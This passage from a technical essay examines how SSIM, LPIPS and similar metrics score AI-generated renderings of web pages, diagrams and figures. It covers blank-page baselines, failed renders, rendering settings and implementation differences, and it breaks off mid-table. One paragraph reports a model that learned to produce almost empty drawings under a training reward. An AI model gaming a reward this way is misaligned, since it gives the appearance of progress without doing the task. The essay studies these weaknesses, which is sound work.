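These numbers measure something different from those in MRWeb. The raters judged how well a drawing fitted the description, not how closely it resembled the original, which the generators never saw. If the description asks for a fox and the original shows one sitting, a good drawing of a running fox deserves a high rating but will get a poor LPIPS score. We should therefore expect a low correlation even from a metric that measured likeness perfectly.

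The ratings were also noisy. The dataset has 2,461 drawings and 2,461 ratings, or one person's opinion per drawing. Blank images automatically received the lowest rating, which probably explains some of the disagreement too.

### Good averages from bad single scores

The SVG study shows how much averaging can help a metric that is nearly useless on single images. Its average LPIPS scores range from 0.52 for GPT-4o, the generator people rated highest, to 0.61 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, the one they rated lowest. Suppose the scores of single drawings from any one generator have a standard deviation of 0.12, a figure invented for this example. The table shows how often the generator with the better average would then get the better LPIPS score.

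| Comparison | Difference in average LPIPS | One drawing from each | Averages of 300 drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.09 | 70% | almost always |
| Mistral 24B and DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.02 | 55% | 98% |

Differences between the reference images can also hide a metric's agreement with people, because some references produce high distances for every attempt. In another invented case, a good and a bad attempt at a simple icon have LPIPS distances of 0.10 and 0.20, and a good and a bad attempt at a crowded illustration have 0.40 and 0.50. People rate both good attempts 4 and both bad ones 2. LPIPS gives the better attempt the smaller distance for both references, but its rank correlation with the ratings over all four drawings is only 0.45 in magnitude, because the bad icon has a smaller distance than the good illustration.

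Both studies pooled their images in this way, so their single-image correlations depend on whether an LPIPS score of 0.2 means the same on every page. LPIPS was trained on forced choices, which did not teach it that consistency. The correlations may therefore understate how well LPIPS picks the better of two attempts at the same page. When a benchmark averages over the same references for every model, the differences between references mostly cancel out.

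Averages can still mislead. In *DOne* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 20 developers and designers compared four systems' copies of 50 web pages and picked the closest. The system with the second-highest CLIP score got 2.6% of the votes.

### How little eight systems prove

A correlation of 0.762 across eight generators has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.95, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to excellent.

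Small changes in the human ratings can change such a correlation considerably. Zini and colleagues list two slightly different sets of average ratings for the eight generators. The rank correlation with LPIPS is 0.77 in size with one set, close to the published value, and 0.96 with the other. No generator's average differs by more than 0.24 points between the sets, on a scale from 1 to 5. The largest effect comes from Ministral 8B, which ranks seventh in one set and fifth in the other, although its average changes by only 0.06.

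Much of the agreement also comes from two generators, the ones that both LPIPS and people rank best and worst. Without them, the correlation between LPIPS and the first set of ratings falls from 0.77 to 0.44. Deutsch and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of summarisation metrics.

### Agreement with the source code

In Image2Struct, Roberts and colleagues checked their image metrics against code instead of human judgments. They had the original source for web pages and LaTeX, so they measured its edit similarity to the model's code and correlated that with each metric.

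| Metric | Correlation with edit similarity | Correlation with SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of Inception features | 0.803 | 0.936 |
| Block earth mover's similarity | 0.794 | 0.934 |
| SSIM | 0.783 | 1 |
| LPIPS | 0.489 | 0.825 |
| Pixel similarity | 0.324 | 0.169 |

(Inception is an image classifier. The block version of earth mover's similarity divides each image into an 8-by-8 grid of patches and takes account of how far they have moved.)

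On these figures, SSIM does nearly as well as the two metrics the team designed, and much better than LPIPS. But edit similarity is a poor substitute for human judgement, since very different code can draw the same picture. In the team's physics example, GPT-4o's almost perfect equation scored 0.462, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's scored only slightly lower, at 0.400, despite a reversed "less than or equal" sign and a misread subscript.

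There is also something odd about the LPIPS column. Roberts and colleagues say that they rescaled LPIPS so that higher means more alike. Yet among the five models whose code rendered for at least 95% of web pages, LPIPS rises steadily as SSIM falls:

| Model | Average SSIM | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.781 | 0.285 |
| GPT-4o | 0.771 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.738 | 0.367 |
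| GPT-4V | 0.708 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.678 | 0.383 |

This pattern suggests that the LPIPS figures are still distances, where lower is better. If so, they should correlate negatively with SSIM, but the published correlation is +0.825.

Failed renders could explain the contradiction. According to the captions, the scores cover successful renders only. But one model whose code rendered for 0.2% of web pages has an average SSIM of 0.001, which is only possible if failures count as zero. If the correlations include those zeros, every failure adds a point where SSIM, LPIPS and edit similarity are all low, and enough such points make any two of these scores correlate. The correlations would then mostly reflect whether the code rendered, and would be weak evidence of how well SSIM or LPIPS scores a finished picture.

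### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *From Pixel to Coding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 6,194 scientific figures drawn with Python, Matlab, R or LaTeX. A jury of three model judges scored each copy from 0 to 100. The paper reports the following rank correlations between the jury's scores and the image metrics across the 24 models.

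| Language | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.786 | −0.738 |
| Matlab | 0.762 | −0.892 |
| R | 0.718 | −0.742 |
| LaTeX | 0.546 | −0.627 |

This looks far better than the results for web pages, but the jury isn't a panel of people. Chen and colleagues also had 12 experts rate 1,000 of the figures. The jury's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.826, but Chen and colleagues did not compare SSIM or LPIPS with the experts' scores directly. If SSIM correlates with the jury at 0.786 and the jury with people at 0.826, the correlation between SSIM and people could in principle be anything from 0.30 to nearly 1.

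Failed code raises the agreement here too, because a failed run gets 0 from the jury and also worsens the image scores. A rough calculation from the published averages and render success rates can remove the failures. It assumes a failed run counts as 0 for SSIM and 1 for LPIPS, which fits the numbers. The table shows the size of the recalculated rank correlations with the jury.

| Language | SSIM, all attempts | SSIM, successful renders | LPIPS, all attempts | LPIPS, successful renders |
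|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| LaTeX | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

(For LaTeX, the published averages give much higher correlations than the paper reports.)

Without the failures, SSIM loses much of its agreement with the jury, while LPIPS keeps most of its agreement. In LaTeX, SSIM barely separates the models. The models' successful drawings average between 0.76 and 0.83 on SSIM, while the jury's averages for the same drawings range from 35 to 85. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the highest SSIM, 0.83, but a jury score of 60, while Gemini 3.1 Pro has an SSIM of 0.81 and a jury score of 85. The calculation is approximate, partly because each model succeeded on a different set of figures and the weaker models may have succeeded mainly on easy ones.

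The benchmark's design probably also helps LPIPS. The prompt gives the model the figure's exact size and the software packages, data and random seed used to make it. The copy therefore starts with the right canvas size and often the right data points, so the large shifts that spoiled the comparison of web pages are much less likely.

### Do better models make the metrics more reliable?

The web-page study gives some reason to expect the scores to agree with people. SSIM and LPIPS worked best on close copies, and stronger models should produce more of them. Among the ten models that the jury rated highest for Python, LPIPS still had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the jury's ratings, and SSIM had 0.62.

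The highest correlation for either metric on close copies of web pages was 0.38, which is still low. Ranking outputs correctly also becomes harder as they improve, because when most are good, the differences a metric must detect are smaller.

A strong model can also score poorly on these metrics. For Python, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked sixth of the 24 models with the jury but nineteenth on LPIPS, although its code ran 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that it writes cautious code that runs reliably but draws generic charts without the original's finer styling. If so, the missing styling lowers the model's LPIPS ranking much more than its jury ranking.

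Even copies that the jury rates highly are far from identical to the original pixel by pixel. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest SSIM for Python, about 0.69 on the charts that rendered, and the jury gave those charts an average of 89. Strong models also don't always produce close copies. With failed runs counted as zero, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average jury score was about 70 on the easiest third of the figures and 30 on the hardest third.

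## Why can an empty page score higher than a real attempt?

Most of a typical diagram is white background. SSIM gives each pair of identical white windows a score of 1, so the average over the page can be high even when everything drawn on it is wrong. This may be one reason SSIM barely separated the models on LaTeX figures in the test by Chen and colleagues.

Let $a$ be the share of windows that contain ink in at least one of the two images, and $s$ the average SSIM of those windows. All other windows score 1, so

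$$\text{MSSIM} = (1-a) + a s = 1 - a(1-s).$$

If ink touches 15% of the windows, a drawing with $s = 0$ still scores 0.85, and one with $s = 0.5$ scores 0.925.

An empty page adds no ink of its own. If the reference has dark ink in a share $r$ of its windows, those windows score close to 0 against white paper, and the empty page scores about $1 - r$. A real attempt usually puts ink in some other places as well, so its $a$ is larger than $r$. It beats the empty page only if $a(1-s) < r$, or

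$$s > 1 - \frac{r}{a}.$$

If a model draws the right amount of ink but puts all of it in the wrong place, then $a = 2r$, and $s$ would have to exceed 0.5 to beat the empty page. But every window with ink in one image is blank in the other, so $s$ is close to 0 and the attempt scores about $1 - 2r$. It loses about twice as much as the empty page because it is penalized both where the ink should be and where the model put it.

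### A thin line in the wrong place

Suppose a white canvas 512 pixels wide has a single black vertical line, one pixel thick. To simplify the arithmetic, this example uses unweighted windows of 11 by 11 pixels and ignores the canvas edges. Every window that covers the line has 11 black pixels out of 121, so its mean is 231.8 and its variance is about 5,374. Compared with a white window, it has a luminance term of 0.995 and a contrast term of $58.5/(5374 + 58.5)$, so it scores 0.011.

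If the model omits the line, the windows centred on 11 of the 512 columns score 0.011 and the other 501 score 1, so the mean is 0.979.

If the model draws the line one pixel too far to the right, the windows centred on ten columns cover both the original line and the shifted one. Their black pixels never coincide, so the covariance is negative, about −537, and each of these windows scores −0.094. The windows centred on two more columns cover only one of the lines and score 0.011. The mean score is 0.975, slightly lower than the empty canvas's, although many people would not notice the shift.

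If the line is 20 pixels off, no window covers both lines. Now 22 columns score 0.011, and the mean falls to 0.957.

| Output | Line 1 pixel thick | Line 5 pixels thick |
|---|---|---|
| Line omitted | 0.979 | 0.971 |
| Line 1 pixel off | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| Line 20 pixels off | 0.957 | 0.942 |

The standard Gaussian window gives 0.981, 0.977 and 0.962 for the thin line, in the same order. Thicker shapes do better after a small shift because most of their pixels still overlap the reference. A line five pixels thick scores higher than an empty canvas when it is one pixel off, but lower when it is 20 pixels off. The effect is therefore strongest for hairlines, small text and thin flowchart arrows, and for any element drawn far from its correct position.

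Small omissions have little effect on the scores for the same reason. *SketchRef* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on sketches that a program had made from photographs, erasing squares of 10 by 10 pixels around key points such as eyes and joints. One square covers only 0.2% of a sketch 224 pixels wide, but it can remove an elbow. The paper concludes that SSIM and LPIPS cannot capture such gaps well. Across 555 drawings of people, however, SSIM still had a rank correlation of 0.54 with how easily art enthusiasts could recognise the pose, compared with 0.33 for LPIPS and 0.66 for the paper's own measure, which compares the positions of joints.

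SSIM and LPIPS scores depend little on how important the damaged part of an image is. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* tested pictures with damage to either the foreground or the background, and found that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores depended mainly on the size of the damaged area.

### Blank paper in LPIPS

White paper dilutes LPIPS too, because positions where both images are blank for some way around add nothing to its average.

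Where one image has a stroke and the other is blank, LPIPS adds a limited distance at each position, however bold the stroke. The activations it compares are never negative, so two normalised vectors are at most 90 degrees apart and, with equal weights, the distance is at most 2. A stroke drawn far from its correct place adds distance both where it is and where it should be, while a missing stroke adds distance only where it should be. Small shifts affect LPIPS less than SSIM, because a later layer has a coarser grid and may respond to the moved stroke in almost the same way.

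Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues (2022) tested larger movements in *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics*. They made five small images by hand, each with a detailed area on a plain background, and moved that area to another place. They then used the distance between network features to compare each original with its moved version and with seven decoys, six of a single plain colour and one of random pixels. When they compared features position by position, as LPIPS does, at least one decoy was closer to the original than the moved version was. This happened for all five images with each of the three networks tested, AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet.

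The result held when they normalised the feature vectors as LPIPS does, but they did not use its learned channel weights, so they tested a close variant of LPIPS. The five test images were also designed to be difficult, so the results don't show how often this happens on real pages. Two other distances ignored position and compared either the averages or the sorted values of each channel. Both passed all five tests but did worse when the background changed colour or gained stains.

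### A white image for code that fails to render

A benchmark has to give some score to code that produces no image. One option is to substitute a white image and score that. *Back2Struct* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model that turns pictures of diagrams into editable SVG code, argues against this in an appendix. One of the two treatments it compares, which it attributes to *StarVector* (2023), an earlier paper on generating SVG, draws every image on a square canvas and replaces failures with plain white. In one example, a model's code rendered successfully but the drawing was imperfect. The white image scored better than the drawing on both SSIM and LPIPS, so the model would have scored better if its code had crashed.

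In another example, the white image reached an SSIM of 0.9088. Yan and colleagues link this to the diagram's proportions. Fitting a long, low diagram into a square leaves a lot of padding, which is white in both images. If a diagram is four times as wide as it is tall, padding fills three quarters of the square. If a white image would score 0.64 against the diagram alone, it scores $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.64$, or 0.91, with the padding included.

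Yan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem and did not count how often a blank white image scores higher than a real attempt. *StarVector* acknowledges that, with constant backgrounds, even empty SVG files "score reasonably" on pixel-based metrics.

### A narrow range of scores

Blank paper also pushes the scores of different models together. Yan and colleagues ran five models on 200 diagrams and scored only the outputs that rendered. A GPT model acted as judge. It compared the SVG code of each output with the reference code and rated the structure, the direction of the connections and the style, for a total from 0 to 100. These are the results for the hard diagrams, whose reference code is longest:

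| Model | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back2Struct | 0.6761 | 0.4077 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.6522 | 0.5974 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6498 | 0.4585 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6457 | 0.4793 | 77 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.6011 | 0.5458 | 69 |

SSIM ranks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from early 2025, above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the judge rates it 32 points lower. The three models' SSIM scores differ by less than 0.007, so their order could easily be chance. SSIM also hardly distinguishes models that the judge rates very differently, which is a stronger finding than the ranking. Over all 200 diagrams, the five models' SSIM scores range from 0.627 to 0.674, while the judge's scores range from 53 to 79.

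SSIM and the judge's score also move in opposite directions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. From easy to medium to hard diagrams, its SSIM rises from 0.606 to 0.638 to 0.652, while the judge's score falls from 57 to 52 to 45. The model may have left out more as the diagrams got harder, since SSIM penalizes omission less than misplacement. The pattern could also be a selection effect. On the full benchmark of 1,000 diagrams, the model's code rendered for only 36% of the hard ones, and those may have been the simplest. The table has no row for a blank page, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

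LPIPS does better here, ranking Qwen2.5-VL-7B last, as the judge does, and well behind GPT-5. But it ranks Back2Struct first, while the judge ranks it third. The judge is also limited because it reads only the code, not the rendered image. Back2Struct was trained on SVG files prepared in the same way as the references, which could raise its score with such a judge.

*StarVector* reports an even narrower range for diagrams. Its seven methods score between 0.859 and 0.890 on SSIM, although some build a diagram from rectangles, arrows and text and others only from blobs and curves. But in 1,948 judgements, 30 participants strongly preferred the larger StarVector model to three of the older methods.

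### Black images and zeros

Yan and colleagues replace a failed render with a black image, which drops SSIM to almost zero wherever the reference is white. In their examples, this markedly lowered every score for failures.

The fix works only if the page is light. If the reference has a pure black background, as some dark themes do, a black image gets the near-perfect score that a white image used to get. If the background is very dark grey, a black image would score almost nothing, because SSIM is very sensitive to small differences near black. The LPIPS formula doesn't guarantee that black gets the worst score either. Sjögren and colleagues found that many channels of the networks respond almost identically to a black-and-white pattern and its negative, because they respond to edges and shapes regardless of which side is dark.

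Image2Struct gives failures a fixed score of zero, which avoids the choice of colour but makes the average depend heavily on how often the code runs. Yan and colleagues apply the full penalty to failures in their main results, which cover all 1,000 diagrams. The fourth column below shows each model's SSIM divided by its render success rate, which is approximately the average SSIM for the drawings that rendered.

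| Model | Render success rate | SSIM with failures | SSIM without failures | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 18.8% | 0.120 | 0.64 | 13 |
| StarVector-8B | 31.4% | 0.217 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 42.8% | 0.289 | 0.68 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.3% | 0.328 | 0.63 | 28 |
| Back2Struct | 71.5% | 0.497 | 0.69 | 52 |

For every model, the drawings that rendered score between 0.63 and 0.69 on average, so nearly all the variation in the third column comes from the success rate. The score also ranks the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B above the version that Yan and colleagues fine-tuned on diagrams, because the original's code ran more often. The judge scores the fine-tuned version higher, even though the judge also gives failures zero. Zero is a fair score when the user gets no picture, but a benchmark that uses it should also report the success rate and the average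 over successful renders.

### Cropping the white space

Cropping removes blank paper before scoring. Yan and colleagues did something similar by leaving out the padding. They kept each SVG's own canvas and stretched both images to 512 by 512 pixels. As they had hoped, scores for imperfect drawings fell.

Stretching, however, distorts shapes. When a diagram four times as wide as it is tall is stretched into a square, circles become tall ovals, and horizontal lines become four times as thick as vertical lines that started at the same thickness. A small vertical shift then lowers SSIM less than a small horizontal one. Stretching can also hide a mistake, because it gives an output with the wrong proportions the same shape as the reference.

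Trimming the margins of each image separately can also misalign the two images. If the model adds a stray mark near a corner, its crop becomes larger than the reference's and everything else shifts out of line. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* found that SSIM fell sharply when only a few pixels were cropped from the edges of pictures, a change people would not notice. Using the same crop box for both images prevents the misalignment, but the box must include any stray marks outside the reference's drawing, or the score won't penalize them. Cropping also can't remove the white space between the boxes of a flowchart.

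### Scoring only inked or edited regions

Another way is to keep the whole image but ignore the pixels that are blank in both pictures. *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) does this for pictures of 3D models on a plain background, because it found that ordinary SSIM tended to give high scores even to poor reconstructions. It averages the SSIM map with a weight of 0 for every pixel that has the background colour in both images and a weight of 1 for the rest. An object that is missing from one image still counts, because its pixels are background in only that image.

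This works well for solid objects but not for thin lines. On the canvas with the one-pixel line, only the pixels of the lines would count. The score would be 0.011 for omitting the line, 0.011 for drawing it 20 pixels off, and −0.094 for drawing it one pixel off. The white paper would no longer inflate the scores, but the attempt closest to the reference would get the lowest one.

The feature similarity index (FSIM), an older metric that El Ghazouali, El Hillali and colleagues (2024) describe in *CSIM*, has a gentler version of this weighting built in. It scores each position $x$ by comparing how strongly the two images contain edges and lines there, and takes a weighted average:

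$$\text{FSIM} = \frac{\sum_x S(x)\,\max\big(P_1(x), P_2(x)\big)}{\sum_x \max\big(P_1(x), P_2(x)\big)} .$$

$S(x)$ is the local similarity, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ measure the strength of such features in the two images. Blank paper has almost none, so it gets almost no weight. The weight is the larger of the two values, so a missing stroke and an unwanted one both count. The formula doesn't need a specified background colour, so it is easier to apply to pages with gradients or photographs. But it gives little weight to a large plain area of the wrong colour.

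When a task changes only one part of a page, a benchmark can score that part alone. *VDE Bench* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,506 edits to pictures of dense documents, such as replacing a phrase or deleting a table cell. Annotators marked the region that each edit should change. The tested models edit the picture directly rather than writing code, but the pages have the same mix of text and blank paper. The table compares SSIM on the full page, SSIM in the marked region, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the region's text, as read by text-recognition software, matches the reference.

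| Model | SSIM, full page | SSIM, edited region | Text match, edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.936 | 0.725 | 0.829 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 0.861 | 0.627 | 0.744 |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.859 | 0.579 | 0.455 |
| JoyAI | 0.787 | 0.544 | 0.743 |

LongCat and Step1X have nearly the same full-page SSIM, even though Step1X got the text wrong far more often. The regional score separates them but still puts JoyAI below Step1X, so restricting the area did not make SSIM a good measure of text accuracy.

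A regional score also misses any damage the model does elsewhere in the image, so Yi and colleagues report a full-image score too. Of the edits, 971 are deletions, and some of these should leave the region blank. A model that wiped such a region clean by accident would get a perfect regional score.

### Subtracting the blank page

Yan and colleagues' last remedy measures how much an output improves on an empty canvas. They use it on the embedding similarity from DINOv2, an image encoder, as part of a training reward, after an earlier reward had led their model to produce almost empty drawings. The same formula works for SSIM. If $q$ is the output's score and $q_\varnothing$ is the blank-canvas baseline, the score of an empty image of the same size against the same reference, the corrected score is

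$$q' = \frac{q - q_\varnothing}{1 - q_\varnothing},$$

with negative values set to 0. An empty page gets 0 and a perfect copy gets 1.

Suppose an attempt at a sparse diagram has an SSIM of 0.94, and an empty page scores 0.90 against the same reference. The corrected score is $(0.94 - 0.90)/(1 - 0.90)$, or 0.40. For LPIPS, the equivalent is $1 - d/d_\varnothing$, where $d$ is the attempt's distance from the reference and $d_\varnothing$ is the empty page's.

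For any one reference, the correction shifts and scales every attempt's score by the same amounts, so it leaves their order unchanged, apart from ties at 0. It therefore cannot make the line drawn one pixel off beat the empty canvas. That line would score −0.19 and the one drawn 20 pixels off would score −1.0, but the correction raises negative scores to 0. Both lines then tie with the empty canvas, and the score no longer shows which attempt was closer.

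The correction changes the averages more because it multiplies score differences by $1/(1 - q_\varnothing)$, which is 2 for a crowded page with a baseline of 0.5, 10 for the sparse diagram and 47 for the canvas with the single line. A benchmark that averages corrected scores therefore gives its emptiest pages the most influence and magnifies small errors on them, such as a slight difference in how two programs smooth the edge of a letter.

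The blank canvas used as a baseline should match the reference's background colour. A white canvas scores near 0 against a dark page, so subtracting its score changes almost nothing, and an empty dark page would still score very well. The background colour is easy to find for a diagram but ambiguous for a web page with several coloured bands.

A benchmark can avoid these side effects by reporting its unadjusted scores beside the baseline. *VectorEdits* (Kuchař, Kadlčík et al., 2025) does this for a task in which language models edit an SVG drawing according to an instruction. A white image has an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the correct result, and the five models score between 0.90 and 0.92. With DINOv2, the white image scores only 0.26, and the models score between 0.81 and 0.84. The baseline depends heavily on the metric, and readers could not infer it from the models' scores alone.

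A second baseline returns the original drawing unedited. It scores 0.96 with CLIP and 0.90 with DINOv2, higher than all five models. An empty page is too easy to beat in an editing task because the model starts with a drawing that is already close to the target.

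## How much of a score comes from the rendering and measuring set-up?

A renderer turns the model's code into an image, a script makes it the same size as the reference, and a library computes the score. Each step has settings that can change the score even if the code stays the same. Some of these changes in score are larger than the gaps between competing models.

### Drawing the picture

Many web pages have one layout for wide windows and another for narrow ones, so the width of the browser window can determine whether two columns appear side by side. If the screenshot covers only the window, the window's height determines how much of the page is scored. Suppose a copy of a page 4,000 pixels tall matches the original perfectly in the top 1,080 pixels and has an SSIM of 0.5 below that. With a window 1,080 pixels tall, the copy would score 1 on a benchmark that never scrolls, like Image2Struct,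 but about 0.64 if the screenshot covered the full page.

Chen and colleagues run every script in a closed environment with fixed fonts, resolution, random seeds and library versions. They fix the fonts because an operating system that lacks one substitutes another, which can spoil the layout. Suppose a paragraph of 600 characters sits in a column 640 pixels wide. At an average of 8 pixels per character, it fills eight lines. With a substitute font that averages 8.8 pixels, it needs nine, and everything below it moves down by a line. If the same machine draws both the reference and the copy, a missing font affects both images and the effect mostly cancels out. But if the reference is a screenshot from another computer, a model can name the right font and still lose points because the machine drawing the copy lacks it.

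Renderers also use anti-aliasing, which smooths edges by giving partly covered pixels an intermediate shade. Suppose again that a white canvas 512 pixels wide has a black vertical line one pixel thick. A renderer that places the line half a pixel further right draws two mid-grey columns instead of one black column. Few people would notice, but with unweighted 11-by-11 windows the SSIM drops from 1 to 0.990. Omitting the line gives 0.979, so the smoothing lowers the score nearly half as much as the omission does.

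The picture the model sees can also differ from the picture the metric uses if different renderers draw them. Yan and colleagues made the images in their dataset with the Chromium browser but used CairoSVG for scoring. They drew both the reference code and the model's code with CairoSVG, so the comparison was even. But if CairoSVG ignores a style that Chromium draws, a model that faithfully copied the style gets no credit for it. One program may also reject code that the other draws, which changes the render success rate.

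Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a worse mismatch in *Vision-as-a-Tool*, which tests coding agents on web pages, SVG drawings and 3D objects. In several cases, the reference pictures in an existing 3D benchmark didn't match the objects they were supposed to show, so a perfect copy of the picture would have shown the wrong object. To fix this, the team rendered new reference pictures from the original code, with the same camera and lighting as for the agents' output.

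### Missing photographs and transparent backgrounds

A model that sees only a screenshot doesn't have the page's image files, so some benchmarks need a placeholder, such as a grey box. Suppose a photograph of 800 by 500 pixels has a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, and the copy replaces it with a flat grey box of the same average brightness. SSIM inside that area is about $58.5/(2500 + 58.5)$, or 0.02. The photograph covers 19% of a 1920-by-1080 screenshot, so the box lowers the overall SSIM by about 0.19. If the benchmark puts the same grey box in the reference, the loss disappears.

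Yang and colleagues avoid placeholders by giving the agents the page's picture files and their sizes, but not their positions. This is fairer to the agents, but it makes part of the page easy to match, so the scores aren't comparable with those of a benchmark that withholds the pictures.

Scores also depend on how the program handles transparent backgrounds. Many icons have no background colour, so the program has to place them on one before comparing them. If it discards the transparency instead, transparent pixels often turn black, because many files store them that way. A black icon then becomes an entirely black square, so any two black icons, such as a house and a bicycle, would get an SSIM of 1.

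### Bringing two pages to the same height

Wan and colleagues padded the shorter page with random noise. A benchmark can also pad it with a plain colour, crop the taller image or stretch one image to fit.

Suppose the original is 2,000 pixels tall and the copy is identical except for 100 pixels of extra white space at the bottom. Cropping the copy or padding the original with white gives an SSIM of 1, while padding the original with black gives about 0.95. Resizing the copy to the original's height lowers the score most, because it squeezes the copy by about 5%. Content 105 pixels down the page ends up 5 pixels too high, and content near the bottom is up to 95 pixels too high. Most lines of text then no longer overlap their counterparts, so the score falls sharply. But cropping can hide real differences, since it would also give an SSIM of 1 if the extra 100 pixels contained an advertisement.

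### Different versions of SSIM

Venkataramanan and colleagues call SSIM a "bendable ruler" because widely used programs compute it differently. They ran 13 versions with default settings on photographs and videos that people had rated. The table shows rank correlations with those ratings for six of the versions. LIVE, like TID2013, is a collection of damaged photographs.

| Version | Shrinks large images first | LIVE photographs | TID2013 photographs | LIVE videos |
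|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-video, rectangular window | yes | 0.950 | 0.744 | 0.745 |
| libvmaf, Gaussian window | yes | 0.946 | 0.755 | 0.695 |
| FFmpeg, rectangular window | no | 0.931 | 0.658 | 0.599 |
| scikit-image, rectangular window | no | 0.930 | 0.639 | 0.668 |
| scikit-image, Gaussian window | no | 0.925 | 0.628 | 0.549 |
| MATLAB, Gaussian window | no | 0.848 | 0.624 | 0.521 |

The team attributes the top two versions' lead to shrinking the image. However, the settings listed in the paper don't explain all the differences between versions. MATLAB and the Gaussian version of scikit-image have similar windows and neither shrinks the image, but their correlations on the LIVE photographs are 0.848 and 0.925.

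**Shrinking.** One common rule is to divide the image's height by 256, round up, and shrink the image by that factor. Venkataramanan and colleagues object that this makes the factor jump, so that an image 510 pixels tall shrinks by a factor of 2 and one 520 pixels tall by a factor of 3. A screenshot 1,080 pixels tall shrinks by a factor of 5, which leaves a 10-pixel-tall letter only 2 pixels tall. This may suit photographs seen from a distance, but it makes the text on a web page illegible.

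Even mild shrinking has odd effects on thin lines. Suppose the program halves the width and height of the canvas with the black line by averaging each 2-by-2 block of pixels.

| Output | SSIM at full size | SSIM at half size |
|---|---|---|
| Line omitted | 0.979 | 0.959 |
| Line 1 pixel off, still in the same block | 0.975 | 1 |
| Line 1 pixel off, in the next block | 0.975 | 0.950 |

The same one-pixel error costs nothing or 0.05, depending on whether the original line happened to be in an odd or an even column.

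Venkataramanan and colleagues found that rectangular SSIM windows did slightly better on photographs than the Gaussian window traditionally recommended. The best sizes were 15 to 20 pixels for mixed damage and 7 to 15 for compression. Evaluating only every fifth window in each direction cut the number of windows 25-fold, with almost no loss of agreement with human judgments.

A paper that reports only "SSIM from scikit-image", a popular Python library, doesn't specify the window size. *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives the library's default as 7 pixels, while *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* describes 11-by-11 windows. *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on comparing scientific data, explains that users must change two options to match the 2004 definition: one switches on Gaussian weights, and the other changes how the program estimates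 variance and covariance. The second has very little effect on a typical score. With a rectangular window of 7 pixels instead of 11, the example with the omitted line scores 0.986 instead of 0.979. That difference is about as large as the gap between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard diagrams. One team measured both models in the same way, so the window can't explain their gap, but different windows could easily produce a gap that large between two papers.

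**Data range.** SSIM's constants depend on the range of pixel values, $L$, which *DSSIM* gives as 255 for ordinary 8-bit images and 1 for images whose values run from 0 to 1. If a program scales the pixels to between 0 and 1 but leaves $L$ at 255, the constants far outweigh the terms computed from the pixels. A completely black page then scores 0.87 against a white one, and erasing black text barely lowers the score.

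*Bayesian multi-exposure image fusion for robust high dynamic range ptychography* (2024), a paper on an imaging technique whose brightness values vary widely, sets $L$ to the difference between the highest and lowest values in the two images. This is reasonable for such data but risky for rendered pages. If a pale diagram and its copy use only levels 200 to 255, $L$ is 55, and the contrast term is 0.23 where the copy omits a faint pattern with a standard deviation of 3. A single black pixel anywhere in the copy raises $L$ to 255 and the contrast term to 0.87, so a stray mark could improve the score.

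**Colour.** If a model draws the red button in medium green, it still gets a perfect SSIM score after the standard conversion to grey. Venkataramanan and colleagues instead use the conversion for high-definition video, which weights red by 0.213, green by 0.715 and blue by 0.072. The red button then has a grey level of 54 and the green one 93, and SSIM inside the button is 0.87. Averaging separate SSIM scores for the red, green and blue channels gives 0.33.

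Including colour in SSIM doesn't reliably bring it closer to people's ratings. On TID2013, SSIM on brightness alone had a rank correlation of 0.634, while the colour versions that Venkataramanan and colleagues tested ranged from 0.302 to 0.756. When they tuned a weighted average of brightness and two colour channels, the best weight for each colour channel was −0.3, so a colour error raises the score. That weighting may have worked on their photographs and videos, but it would give a web page a higher score for having the wrong colours.

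**Pooling.** On TID2013, the usual average of the local SSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.659 with human ratings. Averaging the fourth power of $1 - \text{SSIM}$, which emphasises the worst areas, raised it to 0.747. On the LIVE photographs, the two methods did about equally well. Venkataramanan and colleagues recommend a third method, the standard deviation of the local scores divided by their mean, where lower is better. It did well on their data but can mislead in other uses, because an image that is equally bad everywhere has no variation and gets the same result as a perfect copy.

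### Local and whole-image SSIM

Yang and colleagues report two kinds of SSIM. Local SSIM is the usual average over small windows. Whole-image SSIM applies the formula once, to the means, variances and covariance of all the pixels. The difference matters most for their 3D objects. These are the results for four agents that worked without the team's extra vision tools, averaged over 100 objects:

| Agent | Local SSIM | Whole-image SSIM | MSE (pixels from 0 to 1) |
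|---|---|---|---|
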